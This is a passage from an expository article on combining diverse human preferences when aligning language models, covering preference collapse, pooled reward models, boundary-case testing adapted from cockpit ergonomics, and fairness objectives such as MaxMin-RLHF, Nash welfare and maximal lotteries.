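Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They add a correction to each response's linear score and find the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. A response that nobody has compared has no correction, so they also train the linear part to violate the axioms less on its own. On a dataset of real deliberations, the linear part had 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model.

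How much these failures matter for a large population is unclear. Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, and the proofs show that violations are possible without showing how often they happen. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axioms are more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as honesty and harmlessness. The reward model might then favour an answer that is worse by every principle the developer wrote down.

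### Preference collapse

Strong training can make a policy more one-sided than the scores it learned from. For example, 60% of annotators preferred the long answer, but the policy gave it 88% of the time. A policy trained only to maximise the score always gives the majority's answer, even if only 51% of people prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this disregard of minority preferences "preference collapse".

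The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this effect but adds a bias of its own. For two answers, and with β (the strength of training) set to 1,

trained odds = starting odds × odds implied by the scores.

Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer, but the starting model gives it only 10% of the time. The trained model gives it 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 14% of the time. The answer most users prefer stays rare even with a perfectly accurate reward model. If the starting model had given the short answer 1% of the time, the trained model would give it 1.5% of the time.

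Such lopsided starting points are common. Xiao and colleagues took pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and found that the model usually assigned one response a far higher probability than the other. They suspect this is partly due to length, because every extra word lowers a response's probability.

They replaced the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the policy's answers should match the proportions implied by the scores. Rewarding variety among all possible responses made a still smaller model, OPT-1.3B, write gibberish, because most possible strings of words are meaningless. Rewarding it only among plausible responses reduced the gap between the policy's proportions and those implied by the scores by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

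Matching the proportions of users' preferences does not always satisfy the most people, as the city-street example showed. If 60% of users prefer the short answer and 40% prefer the alternative, a policy that gives the short answer 60% of the time satisfies 52% of users, while always giving it satisfies 60%. The model in the example above gives the short answer 14% of the time and satisfies only 43%, so the bias inherited from the starting model makes it worse both at matching proportions and at satisfying users.

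The case against always following the majority is stronger across many prompts than on a single one, because the same 40% of people could be in the minority every time and never get what they want. If different people are in the minority each time, everyone gets what they want on most prompts.

### The case for pooling

Pooling remains the standard method because it needs only one reward model and no record of who made each choice, and because it gives new users a usable assistant before they have expressed any preference. Procaccia and colleagues note that developers use a single Bradley–Terry model partly for its simplicity.

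Pooling people's comparisons also makes good use of scarce data. Fifteen comparisons are too few to establish one person's taste in response length, but if 100 people share the same taste and make 15 comparisons each, the pooled data show how strong it is to within about 2.5 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues consider a separate model for every user infeasible because each person supplies so little data. The small gains from personal weights suggest that pooling loses little predictive accuracy for now.

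Pooling also does little harm where people mostly agree. Halpern and colleagues note that it has worked well in practice on such tasks. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks responses by average utility if people's reactions to each response vary around that response's average in the same way. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* goes further and concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make the standard method fail.

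Agreement among most users is not always enough, however, because the few who disagree may have much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose including this information lowers utility by 0.05 for 80% of users and raises it by 1 for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 0.16, but if everyone chooses consistently, 80% of choices favour leaving the information out. If people choose with η at 5, the wealthy students choose almost at random because their preference is weak, and 55% of all choices favour including it. Whether pooling protects this minority therefore depends on how consistently the majority expresses its weak preference.

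Developers can pool comparisons and still look for conflicting preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of scores, which is wider when people judge the response differently. Some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the data didn't label which was which. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the same data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the 1st percentile of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in predicting which answers people found helpful fell only from 68% to 66%.

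## Testing a policy against boundary cases

Whatever method a developer uses to combine people's preferences, someone still has to find out whom the trained policy serves, and asking every user is impossible. Cockpit designers can't test every pilot either, so they usually test their designs on boundary cases, which are real or constructed people at the edge of the target population. They assume that a cockpit that fits these people will also fit everyone with a less extreme body.

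When that assumption holds, a few cases can replace a large sample. According to HFES, A. C. Bittner and colleagues designed for 17 cases, 16 on the boundary and one at the centre, and accommodated as many people as they did by designing for a sample of 400. Many companies use only two cases. Högberg, Brolin and Hanson's *Basic Method for Handling Trivariate Normal Distributions in Case Definition for Design* cites a study of Swedish vehicle makers, whose engineers typically tested a workstation on a simulated small woman and a simulated large man. The engineers often argued that the added accuracy wasn't worth the time each extra simulated person took. A developer who tests an assistant on one impatient expert and one anxious beginner is using much the same method.

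### Eight bodies for a cockpit

Zehner began by choosing the measurements that a designer has to consider together. For the women who could become pilots, he chose three measurements of the torso and three of the limbs. He left out measurements such as shoulder breadth, for which the designer needs only a maximum.

Principal component analysis gives each woman two scores, one for overall size and one for how long her limbs are relative to her torso. Each woman is a point on a chart of the two scores, measured in standard deviations, with the average woman at the centre.

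Next, Zehner draws a shell around the average that encloses the share of people the cockpit has to fit. With two scores, the shell is a circle. If both scores are normally distributed, a circle of radius r encloses a share

1 − e^(−r²/2).

Under a normal distribution, a circle with a radius of 2.15 encloses 90% of people, and one with a radius of 3.26 encloses 99.5%. Real body measurements don't follow that distribution exactly, so Zehner adjusts the circle by trial and error until it holds 99.5% of the sample. His figures imply a radius of 3.40.

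He places eight points on this circle, four where it crosses the axes and four midway between them. Finally, he converts each point back into body measurements. Point X, for example, scores 0 for size and 3.40 for long limbs and a short torso. Sitting height correlates at −0.412 with the second score, so X's sitting height is 32.2 inches, which is 0.412 × 3.40 = 1.40 standard deviations below average.

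| Point | Body | Sitting height (inches) | Buttock to knee | Knee height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Large all over | 37.9 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| A | Longest limbs, fairly long torso | 35.5 | 25.9 | 23.0 |
| X | Long limbs, short torso | 32.2 | 24.4 | 21.5 |
| B | Shortest torso, fairly short limbs | 29.9 | 22.0 | 19.1 |
| Y | Small all over | 30.1 | 20.0 | 17.2 |
| C | Shortest limbs, fairly short torso | 32.5 | 19.6 | 17.0 |
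| Z | Short limbs, long torso | 35.8 | 21.0 | 18.5 |
| D | Longest torso, fairly long limbs | 38.1 | 23.5 | 21.0 |
| Average | | 34.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 |

W resembles the large pilot of older specifications and flies with her seat low. X's eyes are 5.6 inches closer to the seat than W's, so X has to raise her seat by that much to get the same view over the aircraft's nose. But her thighs and lower legs are each only a little over an inch shorter than W's, so the high seat brings her knees and shins much closer to the instrument panel and leaves less room for the control stick.

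A designer who checked each of X's six measurements against percentiles would not notice the problem, because only their combination is rare. Each measurement is within the 5th to 95th percentile range, although X's buttock-to-knee length is at the upper limit.

The designers of the T-1, a jet for training transport pilots, did not account for pilots who combine a low eye height with long legs or thick thighs. They laid out the cockpit for the "1st and 99th percentile" pilot and then tested a mock-up. According to HFES, nine in ten female pilots, eight in ten black men and three in ten white men could not have flown the aircraft because their thighs got in the way of the yoke, the equivalent of a steering wheel.

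A boundary case for an assistant might be a user who wants short answers with every risk spelled out. Neither preference is unusual by itself, but if most people who want short answers also dislike warnings, a policy could learn to drop the warnings whenever it shortens an answer. A tester would miss this fault by trying only a user who wants long answers with every warning and a user who wants short answers with few warnings.

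### Why the cases cover fewer people than planned

Ackermann and Wischniewski, in *Comparing Univariate and Multivariate Analysis of Anthropometric Measurements from 3D Body Scans*, tested the method on 1,161 men and 1,152 women of working age in north-east Germany. They used ten measurements relevant to an office desk and chair, and aimed to accommodate 90% of each sex. They kept three components, so their shell was a sphere. They placed 26 points on it and added the average person as a 27th case. They took the smallest and largest value of each measurement among these cases as the design limits, then counted the people who were within the limits for all ten measurements.

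The limits set by the boundary cases included 78.3% of the men and 78.5% of the women, while limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles included only 52.7% and 51.8%. The boundary cases still left out more than twice as many people as planned. Ackermann and Wischniewski note that tests on Brazilian Air Force pilots and on people in north-west Mexico also fell short of their targets.

A designer who wants only a list of limits could do better with ten ranges that each miss 1% of people, since together they would have included at least 90%. Boundary cases are useful because each one is a whole body that a designer can put in a chair, and this count didn't measure that benefit. Someone within all ten limits may still have a combination of measurements that the chair and desk don't fit.

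Dropping components is one cause of the shortfall, and Ackermann and Wischniewski consider it the main one. Their three components explain 79% of the variance in the men's measurements, but that average hides large differences. Their published figures imply that the components explain about 90% of the variance in buttock-to-knee length and only 53% of the variance in the thickness of the thigh. The sphere has a radius of 2.5, so for thigh thickness it extends only

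2.5 × √0.53 = 1.82

standard deviations from the mean. If thigh thickness is normally distributed, about 7% of men are outside that range on this measurement alone.

Using too few points narrows the ranges further, because the most extreme place on the sphere for a given measurement usually falls between two points. For thigh thickness, the sphere extends 1.82 standard deviations but the 26 points reach only about 1.69. Ackermann and Wischniewski calculated an upper limit of 182 mm for men, which is the same as the 95th percentile, so the more elaborate method had no advantage at that end. For buttock-to-knee length, the sphere extends 2.38 standard deviations and the points reach about 2.15. The shortage of points narrows that range more than the dropped components do, so discarded variance can't fully explain the narrow ranges.

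When designers drop nothing, the shell holds about the intended share of people. Högberg, Brolin and Hanson (2015), in *Accommodation levels for ellipsoid versus cuboid defined boundary cases*, drew 90% shells around sets of three measurements for 2,208 women from a US Army survey. The shells held between 89.8% and 90.4% of the women. Separate percentile limits on each measurement held between 73% and 83%, with the lowest shares when the measurements were nearly unrelated. The test counted everyone inside the smooth shell, so it didn't show how well a few points represent that shell.

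Skewed data cause a different error. Ackermann and Wischniewski found slight skewness in one component and thought it made little difference, but skewness in body weight can make a large one. Brolin, Högberg and Hanson showed this in *Skewed Boundary Confidence Ellipses for Anthropometric Data* by drawing 95% ellipses for height and weight in three samples of women. In the two civilian samples, the lightest boundary cases weighed 25 and 27 kg, less than any woman in the data, because an ellipse extends as far below the average as above it, while real weights extend much further above. When they used the logarithm of weight and converted back, those two cases both weighed 39 kg, and the heaviest case in the more recent civilian sample rose from 128 to 138 kg.

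Preferred answer length is probably skewed too. Suppose the average is 300 words and the standard deviation is 200. A boundary user 2.15 standard deviations below average would want an answer of −130 words. A developer can avoid such impossible users by working with the logarithm of length.

Friess (2005), in *Multivariate Accommodation Models using Traditional and 3D Anthropometry*, found that adding measurements and cases tends to raise the share of people accommodated, but that other factors can make the result much less accurate or even invalid. According to Epifanio, Vinué and Alemany, in *Archetypal analysis*, the simplest version Friess examined could leave out nearly half the population. Friess therefore advised designers to check a set of boundary cases against the sample it came from.

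Another remedy is to draw a larger shell than the target requires, which may be why Zehner's 99.5% shell is safer than a 90% one. In the German data, a 99.5% sphere would have a radius of 3.58 and extend 2.61 standard deviations in thigh thickness. About 1% of men would then be outside the range on that measurement, instead of 7%. But a larger shell is harder to design for, and may rule out a chair or a policy that would have served the target population well enough.

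### Archetypes

Epifanio and colleagues argue that principal component analysis is the wrong tool for finding boundary cases because it does not search for extreme people. They propose archetypal analysis, which searches for extreme people directly.

They applied it to 2,420 men from the Air Force's 1967 survey, again using six cockpit measurements. They first removed the most extreme 5% of men, using a measure of distance from the average that allows for correlations between measurements. The method then finds a small number of archetypes whose weighted averages reproduce the remaining men as closely as possible. A man might be 60% one archetype, 30% another and 10% a third. Each archetype must itself be a weighted average of real men, so it can't be a body far outside the data.

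The user chooses the number of archetypes, and Epifanio and colleagues chose seven because an eighth hardly improved the match. Changing the number can change all of them, so the best three archetypes need not be among the best seven. Two of the seven closely resembled Zehner's W and Y, and most of the others were different mixtures of torso and limb length. One was a large man with short arms, at the 86th percentile in sitting height and the 87th in lower-leg length but only the 10th in reach. The eight standard points can't include him, because arm and leg length rise and fall together in the first two components. In a cockpit he might have to push his seat back to make room for his legs and then be unable to reach the controls.

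Epifanio and colleagues also say that no combination of components could produce this man. That can't be literally true, since six components can describe any set of six measurements, but a designer who kept only the first two would miss him.

Epifanio and colleagues' claim that archetypes need no further adjustment is also too strong. They removed 5% of the men so that the archetypes would represent the other 95%, but seven archetypes do this only approximately. Some of the remaining men are more extreme than any mixture of the seven, and Epifanio and colleagues didn't count how many.

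### When passing at the edge is enough

Zehner, Epifanio and their colleagues all assume that a design fitting the extremes also fits everyone between them. The derivation below shows when this is true for a language model. It combines the factor model of preferences with the definition of regret, and doesn't seem to appear in either literature.

Let w be a user's weights on the features of an answer, such as length and caution. Let F(π) be the average features of the answers that policy π gives. The value of the policy to the user is the dot product w · F(π), and the user's regret is

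regret(w) = max over π′ of w · F(π′) − w · F(π),

where π′ ranges over all the policies the developer could have trained. For any single alternative π′, the difference w · (F(π′) − F(π)) is a linear function of w. Regret is the largest of these differences, and the largest of several linear functions is always convex. In other words, for any two users u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

regret(t × u + (1 − t) × v) ≤ t × regret(u) + (1 − t) × regret(v).

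If u and v both have a regret of at most 10, so does every user whose weights are a mixture of theirs. The same holds for any number of boundary users, so a policy that passes for all of them also passes for everyone in their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them.

For example, suppose a developer can choose among three policies. The first scores 8 for detail and 2 for caution, the second scores 2 and 8, and the third scores 6 on both. One user cares only about detail, another cares only about caution, and a third gives each a weight of one half. Under the first policy, the first user has no regret and the second has a regret of 6. The third user values the policies at 5, 5 and 6, so has a regret of 1, well below the other two users' average of 3.

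Other pass marks work the same way. If a user's rating is a constant plus w · F(π), then requiring a minimum rating is a linear condition, and so is requiring that the user prefer the policy to a named alternative. The same method works when users have an ideal answer length, if their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from it. The ideals within a given distance of a fixed length form an unbroken range, so if a 200-word answer suits people whose ideals are 100 and 300 words, it suits everyone whose ideal is in between.

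The hull is smaller than the shell, however. Eight evenly spaced points on a circle are the corners of an octagon, and the developer can't be sure about people between its sides and the circle. The largest circle inside the octagon has a radius of

r × cos(22.5°) = 0.924 × r.

If two normally distributed components describe people's preferences, a circle that holds 90% of people has a radius of 2.146 standard deviations. Testing a policy at eight evenly spaced points on that circle guarantees coverage only within a radius of 1.98, which holds 86% of people. Testing eight points on a 99.5% circle guarantees coverage of 98.9%. To guarantee the full 90%, the developer can move the points out to a radius of 2.32. HFES also lets designers choose between adding cases and moving them further out.

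If a policy fails the full test, the developer can still use boundary users to find the minimum share of people it serves. For example, the users who want the longest and shortest answers may both reject a single fixed answer length. The developer can then move all eight points inwards until they all pass. If they pass at a radius of 1.5, the policy serves at least 62% of people, and perhaps many more.

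### What breaks the guarantee

The derivation fails when people in the middle need something that people at both ends don't. Suppose users differ in how much they know about wiring, and an assistant's instructions for replacing a socket don't mention switching off the power. A beginner reads the instructions and calls an electrician. An electrician switches off the power out of habit. A confident amateur follows the instructions and gets a shock. The harm from the missing warning rises and then falls as knowledge increases, so it isn't linear, and a test on only the two extremes would miss it.

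Physical products have the same weakness when they adjust in steps. HFES describes a seat that can only be fully up or fully down. It may suit the tallest and shortest people but fail many of the people in between, who make up most of the population. Several separate AI models could leave a similar gap.

Preferences outside the chosen components also weaken the guarantee, but there is a limit to how much. Let e be the part of a user's weights that the developer dropped. Then

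regret(w + e) ≤ regret(w) + max over π′ of e · (F(π′) − F(π)).

Leaving preferences out of the components can't add more regret than the best alternative policy would gain on those preferences alone. Suppose the cap on regret is 10 and no boundary user has more than 7. If a different use of emoji could improve anyone's rating by at most 2 points, the developer can safely leave emoji out, because those users' regret would still be at most 9. But someone whose screen reader garbles tables might rate plain text 40 points higher, so that preference needs its own test.

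People with the same traits can still behave differently. In *Anthropometric and Postural Variability*, Reed and Flannagan (2000) examined the driver's position in cars and found that when drivers could adjust the controls over a wide range, differences in posture had nearly as much effect as differences in body size. Two drivers of the same size can sit differently, so a simulated body in one standard posture doesn't represent both. Likewise, two users with the same tastes may phrase a question differently and get different answers. A developer should therefore test each boundary user with several phrasings of every prompt.

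Keeping more components reduces the risk of omission but rapidly increases the number of cases. For three components, the method of Högberg and colleagues uses 6 points at the ends of the axes and 8 at the corners of a box inside the shell. The same pattern needs 2d + 2^d points for d components. Despite the extra points, the guarantee weakens, because in many dimensions most of the shell is far from any of them. The table assumes normally distributed components. Its last column gives the share of people in the largest ball that fits inside the points' convex hull, so the hull itself contains a larger share.

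| Components kept | Radius of a 90% shell | Number of points | Share in the guaranteed ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.15 | 8 | 86% |
| 3 | 2.50 | 14 | 75% |
| 5 | 3.04 | 42 | 52% |
| 10 | 4.00 | 1,044 | 13% |

Boundary users are an efficient test when only two or three dimensions of preference matter. When ten matter, a random sample of the population is a better choice, because its reliability depends on its size, not on the number of dimensions.

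### Choosing boundary users for a model

A developer may not need boundary users. If a reward model can predict how each survey participant would rate each answer, a computer can calculate the regret of all 10,000 participants, not just the extreme ones. Boundary users are useful when each test takes human effort, for instance when people have to read the answers or when engineers want to study failures one at a time.

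Measurement error is a bigger problem here than in cockpit design, because an estimate of someone's taste from a few comparisons is partly chance. The participants with the most extreme estimates are disproportionately those whose errors moved their estimates away from the mean. If half the variance in the estimates is error, someone whose estimate is 2.4 standard deviations from the mean has a true taste that is, on average, 1.2 away on the same scale. A developer who recruited the participants with the most extreme estimates would therefore be testing mostly ordinary users.

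The following procedure takes these problems into account. It is inferred from the ergonomic method, and nobody seems to have tried it on a language model.

1. Start from the list of requirements and set aside those that need only one demanding user, as Zehner set aside shoulder breadth. A person with a screen reader that can't handle tables is one example. Test each of these requirements separately.

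2. For the remaining preferences, such as length, caution and directness, estimate the weights of a sample from the target population. Use a logarithm or similar conversion for any that are strongly skewed, and subtract the estimated measurement error from the variances before looking for components.

3. Keep two or three components. For each preference that this leaves out, estimate how much a different policy could improve anyone's rating. If the gain could take someone over the cap on regret, add a user with that preference to the test.

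4. Place the points slightly outside the target shell. With two components and a target of 90%, that means eight points at a radius of 2.32. Count how many people in the sample are inside the octagon, since the normal distribution may not describe them well.

5. Convert each point back into a description, such as "wants about 80 words, with all the risks and no recommendation". Then look for the real participants closest to it, as Epifanio and colleagues do with their archetypes. Give them a fresh set of comparisons and keep only those whose tastes are still near the point. If nobody is close to a point, the combination may not exist, and the developer should find out why before designing for it.

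6. Show these people the policy's answers to several versions of each task, together with answers from a range of other policies. The gap between a person's rating of the best alternative and of the policy's own answers is a minimum estimate of regret, because a better alternative may exist that nobody showed them. Apply the minimum rating as well as the cap.

7. Repeat the test with some users from the middle of the population. If the policy passes at the edge and fails in the middle, as the wiring instructions did, the boundary test isn't valid for that task, and the developer needs users from across the whole range.

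## Choosing what the single policy should maximise

A boundary test shows whom a policy fails, but if every available policy fails somebody, the developer still has to choose one. That choice depends on the objective, which is the quantity the policy should maximise. In the three-group example, groups A, B and C have 48, 32 and 20 users. Policy 1 is worth 10, 5 and 3 points to users in these groups, policy 2 is worth 6, 7 and 4, and policy 3 is worth 5, 4.5 and 5.5. Suppose a policy accommodates a user if it is worth at least 6 points to them.

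| Objective | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean utility | 7.00 | 5.92 | 4.94 | Policy 1 |
| Largest accommodated fraction | 48% | 80% | 0% | Policy 2 |
| Highest utility for the worst-off group | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | Policy 3 |
| Smallest regret for the group with most regret | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | Policy 1 |

Policy 3 is best for the worst-off group, but it accommodates nobody. If the developer measures regret instead of utility, policy 1 is best, because it leaves no group more than 2.5 points below its utility under its favourite policy. None of the policies accommodates group C, whose highest utility is 5.5, so serving that group requires a new policy rather than a different objective.

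### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to raise the lowest average reward of any group. The developer has to choose the number of groups but doesn't need to know which group each person belongs to.

1. Start with one reward model for each group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' choices. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
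4. Score the policy's answers with every reward model and find the group with the lowest average score.
5. Update the policy to raise that group's score, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Return to step 4.

Step 4 has a weakness because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores. Adding 5 points to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions but can change which group seems worst off. The developer therefore has to set a common zero, for instance by giving the starting model's answers an average score of zero in every group.

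Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with what they call an impossibility result. Let η be a group's share of the annotators. With two groups, let ε be the distance between their preferences. A policy trained on one pooled reward then falls short of the best policy for the group by at least

constant × ε × (1 − η).

The constant depends on the reward model's features and on the penalty. The guaranteed shortfall is nine times as large for a group with 10% of the annotators as for a group with 90%.

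This result is narrower than its name suggests. It compares the pooled policy with one made for a single group, and when groups conflict, no single policy can serve every group as well as a policy made for that group alone. The result shows that pooling causes a loss that can fall mainly on minorities, but it doesn't show that another objective would remove that loss.

In the smaller MaxMin-RLHF experiment, 80% of simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. A model trained on pooled rewards wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The experiment did not test conflicting preferences, because a review can easily be both.

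In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played two groups of annotators with different tastes and judged answers to 50 prompts. When one group had ten times as many annotators as the other, the smaller group preferred the pooled model's answers to the starting model's 45% of the time. With equal groups, the pooled model won 52% of the time. MaxMin-RLHF, also trained on equal groups, won 60% of the time. Almost half of the 15-point improvement therefore came from balancing the data rather than from the new objective.

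A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is unreliable. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) address this by learning one set of features from everyone and separate weights for each group, much like the factor model of preferences. They compared the minority's average score under both methods with its score under a policy trained on the true rewards.

| Task | Minority's share | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF | True rewards |
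|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.808 |
| Maths problems | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.415 |
| Maths problems | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.415 |

In the maths task, the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted elaborate ones. Sharing features helped a great deal when the minority was small but did slightly worse than separate reward models when the minority's share was 15% or 20%.

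Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Each group has a weight. After each comparison, the algorithm raises the weight of the group it came from according to how badly the policy predicted the choice, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the policy, with larger adjustments for groups with more weight, so groups whose choices the policy has predicted badly gain influence.

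Ramesh and colleagues tested this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and the worst-served country did better than under ordinary training. But each prompt included information about the group, so the policy could answer differently for each country, and the experiment didn't test one behaviour for all five. They acknowledge that the method has little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. A group with inconsistent answers could also keep a high weight even if no policy could predict its answers better.

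Some newer methods give every group some weight at each step instead of training only on the worst-off. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) keep a running average of each group's scores, which range from 0 to 1, and give a group 2.7 times the weight of another whose average is 0.1 higher. They trained small models to match survey answers from different countries and American demographic groups. Their method raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% compared with simple averaging. In most tests it also had a higher average score than training on the worst-off group alone, but the smallest model's average on one task was lower (0.780 against 0.823). The target answers were another model's predictions of survey responses, so people never judged the results.

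Serving minorities better can also change which group is worst served. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), pooled training matched the majority's preferences 56% of the time and those of two minorities 40% and 41%. Separating the groups raised the minorities' figures to 73% and 69% and the majority's to about 64%. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, but the majority became the worst-served group.

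### Between the mean and the worst-off

A developer doesn't have to choose between the mean and the minimum. Srewa and colleagues build on an earlier formula that covers both:

(1/α) × log(average over users of e^(α × utility)).

As α approaches 0, the formula gives the mean, and as α becomes very negative, it gives the lowest utility. In the three-group example, policy 1 is best when α is 0, policy 2 when α is −1, and policy 3 when α is −2. α expresses how much extra weight the developer thinks people with low utility should have, and the data do not determine it.

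Nash welfare, another compromise, multiplies everyone's utilities instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but if we take one person from each half, the product of their utilities is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so Nash welfare favours the more equal outcome.

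*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) turns this into a training method. The algorithm estimates each party's reward with a margin of error, uses the least favourable reward within that margin, and looks for the policy with the highest product. The same error guarantee applies to the mean and the worst-off rule, so the choice between the three depends on fairness rather than on which is easiest to learn.

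In the three-group example, Nash welfare is highest for policy 1 when the product has one factor per user. The geometric means, which put the products back on the original scale, are 6.30, 5.81 and 4.93. With one factor per group, regardless of size, Nash welfare is highest for policy 2. The choice of zero point can also change the result. If a user would get 3 points without any assistant, and the developer counts only the gain above that, policy 1 gives group C no gain, so its product is zero and policy 2 has the highest product.

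Halpern and colleagues point out that pooled comparisons don't contain enough information for these objectives, because they don't distinguish indifferent users from polarised ones. To measure the accommodated fraction, a developer also has to ask people directly whether an answer is acceptable, because a comparison only shows which answer is better.

### A policy that no other beats in a vote

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose comparing answers in pairs by majority vote. If one answer beats every other, the policy should always give it. In the three-group example, this rule selects policy 2.

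Sometimes there is no such winner. Suppose three equal groups want different kinds of moral advice.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendation | Considerations | Clarifying question |
| 2 | Considerations | Clarifying question | Recommendation |
| 3 | Clarifying question | Recommendation | Considerations |

Two thirds of people prefer a recommendation to considerations, two thirds prefer considerations to a question, and two thirds prefer a question to a recommendation. Whichever response the model always gives, a majority would prefer another. A maximal lottery instead picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that it at least ties, on average, with every alternative. Here it gives each response a third of the time.

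Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery. During training, one model predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The policy competes against versions of itself, and training makes the winning answers more likely.

It is unclear how often such a policy would vary its answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes that people's rankings vary randomly and proves that, for a fixed number of annotators, the probability that any answer beats all others falls to zero as the number of possible answers grows. Under that assumption, a Nash policy would nearly always vary its answers. But where most people share a favourite, the policy gives that answer every time, and the minority gets no more from it than from a strongly trained pooled model.

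### Ranking policies instead of adding utilities

Using a mean or a worst-off rule requires comparing one person's utility with another's. If group A's members use larger numbers than everyone else, so that their true utilities are 40% of what they report, policy 2 has the highest mean instead of policy 1.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid this problem by measuring the share of possible policies that each person likes less than the chosen one. Doubling someone's utilities doesn't change that share. They then look for the policy that makes the smallest share as large as possible. If the possible policies in the three-group example are all the mixtures of the three, the best one uses each about a third of the time, and every group prefers it to 54% of the alternatives.

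There is always a policy that everyone finds at least as good as 1/e, or about 37%, of the possible policies. The possible policies form a solid shape, and for each person, a flat cut through any policy separates the better policies from the worse ones. Any flat cut through the shape's centre of mass leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so the policy at that point meets the guarantee whatever people want.

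There is often a better policy than the centre. To find it, the algorithm starts with a share, such as 60%, and uses random policies to estimate the utility each person would need for that share. A linear programme, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, then checks whether one policy can reach all those utilities. If one can, the algorithm tries a higher share; otherwise it tries a lower one.

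Alamdari and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task of monitoring five warehouses for ten people, who cared about different warehouses and rated losses on different scales. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. The index was 0.06 under their method, 0.20 when they maximised total utility and 0.21 when they maximised the lowest utility. Maximising the lowest utility did badly because it treated people with larger penalties as worse off.

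Applying this to a language model would require a sensible set of alternative policies to compare against. A random policy writes gibberish, so for every user, nearly any assistant would beat 99% of all possible policies. A developer could compare against plausible assistants instead, but could change the result by choosing which ones to include.

### Maximising the accommodated fraction

In the notation of the boundary test, user i's utility is w_i · F(π). Suppose that user i needs a utility of at least c_i. The developer wants to satisfy as many of these inequalities as possible:

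maximise the sum of a_i, subject to a_i × c_i ≤ w_i · F(π), where each a_i is 0 or 1.

If a_i is 1, the policy has to meet user i's requirement. If a_i is 0, the condition only requires a utility of at least zero, which always holds if utilities are never negative. A user with several requirements has one inequality for each, all with the same a_i, so the user counts as accommodated only if the policy meets all of them.

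Mathematicians call this the maximum feasible subsystem problem. Checking whether one policy can satisfy a given set of users is easy, but choosing the set is hard because 1,000 users have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) reports that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and that even good approximations are hard to find.

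How hard it is to find the policy that serves the most people depends on the standard for counting someone as served. Alamdari and colleagues prove that if people count as served only when they get their favourite policy, no fast method can guarantee a count within a factor of about √n of the best possible for n people, unless P equals NP. That factor is about 100 for 10,000 people. If people count as served when they prefer the policy to at least a third of the alternatives, the problem is easy, because the policy at the centre of mass of the alternatives serves everyone.

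The number of preference dimensions also matters. With two dimensions, each user's requirement is a straight line that separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. A thousand lines divide a plane into at most about 500,000 regions, and every policy within a region satisfies the same users, so a computer can check one policy from each region. With ten dimensions, the same number of users can produce more than 10²³ regions. The general result is therefore less discouraging for a developer who needs only two or three dimensions or has only a few groups.

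For larger problems, *Faster Maximum Feasible Subsystem Solutions for Dense Constraint Matrices* (2021) recommends approximate methods based on linear programming. One such method finds the policy with the smallest total shortfall, drops the user whose removal reduces that total most, and repeats until the policy satisfies all remaining users. It is fast, but it may drop more users than necessary.

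Neither approach suits the usual way of training a language model, which is to make many small adjustments. A small adjustment rarely moves anyone across the pass mark, so the number of people who pass usually stays the same and doesn't show which adjustments help. The developer needs a surrogate, an easier objective that tends to give similar results.

The simplest surrogate is the total shortfall,

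sum over users of max(0, c_i − utility of user i).

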